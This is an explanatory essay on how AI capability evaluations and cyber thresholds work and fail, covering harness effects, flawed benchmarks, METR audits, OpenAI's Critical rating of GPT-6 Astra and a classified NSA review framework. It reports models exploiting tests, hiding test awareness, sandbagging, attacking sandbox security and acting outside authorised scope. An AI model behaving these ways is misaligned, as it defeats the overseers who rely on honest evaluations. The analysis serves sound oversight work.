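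A company wants its model to score high at a product launch, but it has a reason to want a low score on a test that could delay a release, and so to put little effort into elicitation. A model's score can depend heavily on its harness, the software that connects it to the task. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. On one day in September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with a standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context, the information available to it as it works.

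The 37-point difference came from the test set-up alone, and both scores are genuine. ARC Prize uses the lower one to compare models from different companies, because the standard harness gives no company an advantage. For a safety decision, the higher score is usually more relevant, since a determined attacker would also look for the best set-up. If a rule required safeguards at a score of 80 per cent, a company could run only the standard test, report the result truthfully and avoid the safeguards.

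### Faults in the tests themselves

A test can mislead even when neither the developer nor the model cheats. In SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, models fix problems in real software and automated tests check the result. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 per cent of the audited problems (about 82, or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

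Faulty tests make a model look weaker than it is, while problems it has already seen make it look stronger. The total score doesn't show which effect is larger, and this probably differs between models. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, although developers had relied on it for years.

Mistakes in the analysis can also distort the results. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical error in its published horizons, and the correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, which makes it easier for outsiders to find such errors.

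Outsiders can also check the assumptions behind the measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for an AI system by the same amount. Fithian finds that this is roughly true for most task lengths, but that tasks of two minutes and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. A developer that plans safeguards by extending the trend could be surprised by a sudden jump in that range, or mistake it for a lasting acceleration.

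### Private tests and outside evaluators

Keeping test items private prevents a developer from training on them, at least until they leak. METR sets up its software on a small group of practice tasks and then tests the model on a separate, larger group. When it runs private tasks on open models, it requires the companies hosting them to keep no data. Some governments go further and keep a whole benchmark secret. But privacy does not stop a model from finding a hidden answer during the test, as Sol did, and it makes faulty items harder for outsiders to spot. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench because it could read the problems. For private tests, evaluators could let a few independent specialists inspect the items under a confidentiality agreement.

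An outside evaluator is less likely than the developer to run a weak test on purpose, but it needs more than ordinary access to the product. A reviewer who saw only the final scores could not tell legitimate successes from exploits. OpenAI gave METR a version of Sol without the usual restrictions, along with the model's unedited reasoning. METR searches for cheating both automatically and by hand, and several people review the suspicious runs. It says a full measurement takes about 1,000 runs and usually at least one to two weeks.

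In return for the access, METR had to get its report approved by OpenAI's communications and legal teams. METR says the teams were checking for confidential information and that its conclusions did not change. But OpenAI had a legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR got better terms, though not full freedom, when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether the findings depended on that material.

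The access was still valuable. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Results from unreleased models made it much harder to argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting acceleration, which he notes someone could argue from Anthropic's public models alone. Outsiders could not have found this themselves, and they can't fully check it because of the redactions.

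*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance to show how far readers can rely on an audit. The lowest matches the best current practice. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. Under the proposal, auditors could also choose their own measures, companies could not shop around for a favourable auditor, and findings would lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer held. The last rule would suit AI well because a change of harness can alter a result as much as a new model does.

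### Several measures and a safety margin

Using several tests makes the overall result harder to game, but only if the tests can fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three tests has a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability. If the failures are independent, all three miss it only 0.8 per cent of the time. If the model detects that all three are tests and changes its behaviour, the failures are no longer independent, and the chance that all three miss the ability could be 20 per cent or more.

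Records of real work provide a more independent check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's AI agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They completed 35 per cent of tasks that would take four to eight hours. This is far short of completing a week's work half the time, which is roughly what METR's November update implies for GPT-6 Astra.

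Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds a similar gap at a stricter standard of 80 per cent success. After adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, he estimates a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart and a general capability index are 33 and 41 times as long. He concludes that the charts badly misrepresent AI's real abilities.

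That goes too far, because the two kinds of measurement cover different work. METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to check, and METR times people who are new to them. Naam notes that an expert who already knew the work could be as much as ten times faster. The company figures also have weaknesses, since OpenAI and Google supplied them and much of the work they measure is hard to grade. But the gap is a good reason not to assume that a model with a one-week horizon on METR's tasks can do a week of any research job. For a safety decision, an evaluator should choose the measures before seeing the results, so that a company can't drop the one that looks worst.

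A safety margin allows for the remaining error. Suppose a company's policy requires stronger safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours. Sol would not need them at its standard estimate of 11.3 hours. If the policy instead used the top of the confidence interval, Sol would just reach the threshold under the standard way of counting cheating and comfortably exceed it under either of the other two. The company would then require stronger safeguards whichever way METR counted cheating.

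The company also needs a margin for progress between tests. If horizons double every 3.6 months and the company tests a model in training every six months, the model's horizon could grow by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, before the next test. To have safeguards ready at 40 hours, the company would have to act when the measured horizon reaches about 13 hours. This assumes one company's model improves as fast as the general trend, which it may not.

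A margin's usefulness depends on the test behind it. When an interval extends to 11,400 hours, a rule based on its upper end would require safeguards for almost any advanced model. The company would then need a harder test, because it would learn nothing from widening the margin further.

### Watching models after release

Monitoring can catch behaviour that a model doesn't show in a test. According to METR, OpenAI monitored Sol extensively inside the company and shared incidents it found with METR. OpenAI also avoided training the model on its written reasoning, because punishing bad intentions there could teach the model to hide them while still acting on them. METR says that traditional pre-release tests can't establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring, and that evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to find out.

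Monitoring comes too late to prevent the first serious misuse, and once a company publishes a model's weights, it may be unable to see how people use the model. Monitoring also depends on the company looking for problems and reporting what it finds. For testing, it is mainly useful as a check on earlier results. If a company finds that users are getting a model to do something the model failed to do in tests, the company should repeat those tests with better elicitation and reconsider every decision based on the old score.

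### Misreported and engineered compute

A developer can misreport training compute by leaving out part of a run, undercounting its chips or claiming that they ran less efficiently than they did. A large lie is difficult to hide. To present a run of 10^26 operations as one of 10^25, a developer would have to conceal 9 × 10^25 operations. At the A100's rated speed, that is about 470,000 chip-weeks, or 9,000 chips running for a year. Rental bills, electricity use and staff would provide evidence of the missing compute, and an auditor could compare the reported total with the model's size and training data. A developer just above a threshold could understate its compute by a fifth with much less risk, because the European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent.

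Keeping the compute total low by design is harder to deal with, because the developer doesn't have to lie. It can use the European exemptions for distillation and published synthetic data, or get more of the model's ability from inference. An auditor who checked every chip-hour would find the reported total correct.

Test results can be gamed in more ways than a compute total, and some of these ways are much harder to detect. Exploits often leave evidence in the record of a run, although METR can only count those it finds. An outside evaluator can expose a weak test by repeating it with better tools, and can use new private items to check whether a developer trained for the old ones. The hardest case to detect is a model that recognizes it is being tested but shows no sign of this in its reasoning, and none of the remedies reliably reveals it. A large misstatement of compute is therefore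 easier to detect than a carefully gamed test result, if the auditor can see the developer's records.

Checking the records would not help with a capable model that really did use little compute, such as DeepSeek-V3. Its benchmark scores, whatever their faults, showed how capable it was.

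## Two cyber capability lines: OpenAI's Critical level and the NSA's classified benchmark

A test result is most useful when someone has decided in advance what to do about it. In 2026 OpenAI and the US government each acted on a line defined by what a model can do in cybersecurity. OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached the level it calls Critical, and released the model with restrictions two days later. The government finished a framework under which the National Security Agency (NSA), a military intelligence agency, uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are capable enough to warrant early review. Unlike OpenAI, which applies its definition to its own products, the NSA has no model to sell, but only OpenAI's definition is public.

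### How OpenAI defines Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI abilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is a far higher bar than the 50 deaths or $1 billion in California's law. The policy sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of the three categories it tracks, which are biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement abilities.

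In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit familiar kinds of attack, for example by automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. Critical is the level for models that pose a new kind of threat. A model reaches it if, with no human help, it can produce working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. A zero-day exploit is a working way to break in through a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

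OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model with High capability, and also during development if the model reaches Critical. For a Critical model, its policy is to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI first runs automated tests, having set in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. Specialists can then investigate further. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The testers should use a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best available tools and settings, and treat the result as a lower limit on what users will get from the model. This is the right approach for a safety test because a harness can change a score substantially.

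The policy has no minimum amount of compute. It covers distilled models with unexpectedly large gains, and existing models if OpenAI decides to publish their weights or add major features. A compute threshold would miss many of these cases.

Its weak point is the standard for safeguards once a model crosses the line. They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI doesn't say what probability of harm would be low enough, so the capability threshold isn't tied to a risk threshold. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls even the standard for High models "super vague" about how much assurance is enough.

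### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that the company had concluded the night before, based on recent tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It also promised to let government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra.

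OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. The new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much compute as the work it watched.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra Critical and described some of the evidence. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a private version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

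Experts also tried Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built a complete attack on the browser that ran Astra's commands on the computer itself once someone opened a file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

This is much closer to real danger than an exam score or a practice network without defenders. But the definition refers to "many" critical systems, and the post describes only one browser and one operating system in any detail. Unless OpenAI has unpublished evidence about others, the rating depends on the reasonable but untested assumption that a model able to break these two could break many more.

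OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Most users got a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. A small group of testers got the full cyber abilities, and OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue access programme. The company warned that the safeguards might block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

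In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to get round its cyber restrictions, up from 59 per cent for Sol. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 59 per cent of the time (1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59). The real risk should be lower, because separate classifiers also screen requests and OpenAI looks for signs of misuse across conversations. Modelling the risk would require knowing how often a determined attacker gets past all of these layers together, but OpenAI doesn't give that figure.

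Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says OpenAI then dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws, which it also rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that only a small group of vetted customers received it at first.

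### What a compute figure could not have shown

OpenAI changed its precautions for Astra on 7 August because of what the model did in tests; its training compute had not changed. If leading models now take around 10^27 operations to train, as David Sacks says, Astra and far less capable models were probably all above every compute threshold in force. A compute rule could have required OpenAI to test Astra, but the company couldn't have used the compute figure to predict the results or decide who should get which version.

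The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to fit into either approach. The reported problem was the model's conduct, which neither a more accurate test of hacking ability nor an exact count of training operations would have revealed. Testing only whether a model can break into a system doesn't show whether it will do so without being asked. OpenAI's policy accounts for this possibility by treating malicious users and misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend, as separate routes to harm.

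A compute threshold would have been more useful at the start of training. OpenAI learned how capable Astra was only after it had a model to test, and then had to pause work and move it into more secure environments. The summer's incidents occurred during testing, before any release decision, so a company needs strong security before it knows the test results. A rule based on planned compute could require that security from the first day of training. OpenAI now requires monitoring for training and tests that involve tools whenever a model is at least as capable as Sol. This partial substitute tracks capability more closely than a compute threshold would, but the company still has to guess how capable an unfinished model is.

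### What outsiders could check

If OpenAI reports a previously unknown software flaw, the software's maintainers can confirm that it exists and judge how serious it is. Nobody could safely check a biological rating so directly. CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its developer, classified as high severity. OpenAI says the model also helped produce working exploits for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI had disclosed 304 critical findings to Linux's maintainers.

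A confirmed flaw shows that the model and its users found something real, but not how much the people contributed, how many attempts failed or whether an attacker could do the same. The maintainers' answers would therefore help to confirm a Critical rating, but they could not confirm that a model is below the Critical level, because a company could report fewer flaws than it found.

Outsiders can check much less of the rest. OpenAI's September post doesn't credit any of Astra's capability results to a named outside evaluator, and the new V8 test is private. The company reports that Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of runs in one simulated test and that Astra never did. The post doesn't give the number of runs, and a model that recognised the test as a trap would also avoid attacking.

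Public records at least let readers see when a company revises its tests. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) noted in Astra's system card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and added Astra's results on the new versions.

### A line the company can move

A company can change a threshold it set for itself. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of OpenAI's framework, included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

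The change can reasonably be defended. If one careful company pauses while a careless one continues, the pause may not reduce the overall risk, and the careful company loses influence over the others. But competition also makes companies reluctant to pause, so a pledge that lapses under competition gives little protection when people most need it. If the leading companies stay close together, none of them will have the lead that Anthropic's condition requires.

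OpenAI's framework has had a similar clause since 2025. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, but only if OpenAI itself judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update it before any model reached Critical. It nevertheless rated Astra under the 2025 definitions. On 18 August, OpenAI had said only that it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already under way. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no new version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

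OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before it rated Astra Critical. The company can argue that its rule about halting development did not apply because it had by then specified and put in place the safeguards it needed. That may be right, but an outsider cannot test the claim, because the framework contains no Critical standard and OpenAI decided what the standard was at the same time as it decided that it had met it.

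Its conduct in August still deserves some credit. It delayed valuable work when the law apparently didn't require it to, even though Anthropic's change six months earlier had shown that a company could drop a pledge to pause. Publishing a policy also imposes some discipline, because readers can compare versions and criticise the changes. A compute threshold written into law is harder to change, since doing so usually takes legislation or a formal rule.

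### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It deals mainly with defending computer systems, and section 3 covers new AI models. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the order as a response to models that can find and exploit serious flaws by themselves, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

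Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber abilities of AI models, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached that level, after consulting other officials. The order doesn't mention training compute.

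Second, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. This limited release may come well before the public one. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

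The section states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. A developer can refuse to take part, and the order gives the government no power to block a release, even if the results are alarming. Mondaq's legal analysis suggests that participation may become nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny from security officials.

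| | OpenAI's Critical level | "Covered frontier model" |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Cyber, with separate Critical levels for biological and chemical abilities and for AI self-improvement | Cyber only |
| Definition | Public | Classified |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal group | The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials |
| What follows | Safeguards during development and before release | Government access for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees |
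| Who can change it | OpenAI | The agencies that maintain the benchmark, or the president |

### A framework the public cannot read

The agencies met their deadline. *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News, 2026) reported on 3 August that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with industry partners the next day. Officials would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

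By 9 September, a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish it. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that developers of open-source models had largely missed the preview that the big companies received. Leaving these developers out is odd because model weights cannot be recalled once they are published.

According to the latest accounts, the framework is still secret. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had not released it. A month later, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) noted that there was still no public definition of a covered frontier model or established criteria for trusted partners.

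### The case for secrecy and its price

Hickok (2026) criticises the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but gives the main reason for classifying the benchmark, which is that adversaries who could read the test might work out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Publishing the test items would also let a developer prepare for them.

Preparation can push a score in either direction. OpenAI built its private V8 test because training on public material might have made Astra look more capable than it was. A developer that wants to avoid scrutiny has an incentive to make its model look less capable. Suppose a published test has 100 tasks, the line for review is 50, and a model can do 60. If the developer trains it to fail 20 of those 60, it scores 40 and escapes review. The model would still score about 60 on 100 new tasks of the same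 difficulty, and the difference would reveal what the developer had done.

Fresh tasks are a good defence, but they are scarce. A model with a true success rate of 60 per cent would score below half about 13 per cent of the time on 20 tasks, and about 2 per cent of the time on 100. OpenAI's 20 flaws were enough to show a large difference between Astra and Sol, but would not reliably show which side of a line a model is on.

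Secrecy makes other errors harder to find. Outsiders can't point out faulty tasks, as OpenAI did with a public coding benchmark, or argue that the line is in the wrong place. They also can't tell whether the NSA treats companies equally. Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Developers whose staff lack security clearance may not learn how the test works either.

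It is realistic to worry that the government will treat companies unequally. Tom's Hardware reports that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the company is challenging in court. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's leading models under an export-control order. There may have been good security grounds for both measures. But if the NSA later designates a model from a company in dispute with the government, outsiders will not be able to tell whether the designation is based on the test results.

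The kinds of information in a classified benchmark need different amounts of protection. The tasks and the flaws a model finds should be protected, at least until someone has repaired the flaws. A description of the dangerous ability needs much less protection. OpenAI's definition of Critical has been public since April 2025, and knowing it doesn't help a model find an unknown flaw in a hardened system. An adversary would learn very little from the number of models reviewed and the length of each review.

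### A public screen before a secret test

De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models before release and that some of its methods should stay classified. She proposes a public screen, based on compute or capability, so that developers know whether their models will face the classified tests. The American government set a precedent with its export controls on encryption, when it published the strength above which rules applied but kept its assessment methods secret.

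De Mooy also wants a developer to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review its model. Only a compute screen can fully meet that requirement. But she acknowledges the familiar weaknesses of compute, so she would combine the screen with tests for dangerous abilities and checks on major changes after training.

In the best version, either a large training run or a high score on a public hacking benchmark would be enough to trigger the classified test. Training size would trigger it in advance, and the benchmark would catch smaller models later. A developer could still avoid the classified test by training a small model to do badly on the public benchmark, and the error would then go uncorrected. Random checks on models below both thresholds would discourage this, but a voluntary framework can't impose them.

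A screen also only determines who enters the review. De Mooy points out that the order doesn't say when the 30 days begin, what justifies an extension or what happens when they run out. She would let the developer release the model at the end unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. That would protect a company from open-ended delay, but if testers found something worrying on day 29, officials would have to act very quickly. She would also allow a limited delay to gather more evidence, which would help as long as it couldn't be renewed indefinitely.

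### Independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, argues that nobody with the necessary expertise is in a position to catch the NSA's mistakes, because the agency's director influences the standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances, and restrictions on their outside work keep them from depending on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services after an outside assessment.

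This would improve the benchmark without publishing it. A second team could run the same tasks with different tools, check those tasks for faults and report whether it got the same result. But METR needs at least one to two weeks for a full measurement, so doing two assessments in a row could use up most of the 30 days. Running them in parallel would be faster and would also keep the second team from being influenced by the first team's result.

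The centres would be independent of the developers but less independent of the government, because they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A centre that disagreed with the NSA's director would be contradicting part of its own sponsor. The arrangement would be stronger if the centre also sent its findings to Congress and the government published how often the centre and the NSA disagreed, neither of which would reveal any test items.

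The Federation separately proposes that the government's standards institute publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. This is the easier reform, since the qualifications a hospital or power company needs for early access need not be secret. De Mooy says roughly 100 organisations have access and were chosen without published criteria. A wrong choice could give a dangerous model to a careless organisation or deny it to one whose systems badly need repair.

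### What an audit can add

Besides testing a model as an assessor does, an auditor can examine whether the people responsible for it followed their own rules. At OpenAI, an auditor could check whether the company set the threshold scores before running the tests, whether leadership's decision matched the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and whether customers with full access had passed the promised checks. OpenAI's framework provides for outside evaluation of models when it is "available and feasible", but the company decides when a release needs it.

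An auditor could also confirm a pause, and compute records would be the best evidence. A run as large as the one OpenAI put on hold would occupy many chips, and the auditor could check their logs and electricity use to see whether it had stopped. A pause would be much easier to verify than a claim that a model is well behaved.

The equivalent for the NSA would be an auditor with security clearance and access to every designation, who could compare how the agency treated similar results from different companies. De Mooy suggests requiring the reviewing authority to notify Congress or an inspector general, a department's internal watchdog, if it fails to report on its work. She also suggests publishing yearly figures on reviews and their outcomes. These measures would keep the tests classified but make favouritism harder to hide.

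Congress could require audits. De Mooy mentions the proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which combines independent audits and security testing with a threshold of 10^26 operations, and several state and federal proposals take a similar approach. But if auditors check only whether a company followed its own policy, Anthropic could pass both before and after it removed its pledge to pause. To judge whether the remaining safeguards were strong enough, auditors would need a standard that the company couldn't rewrite.
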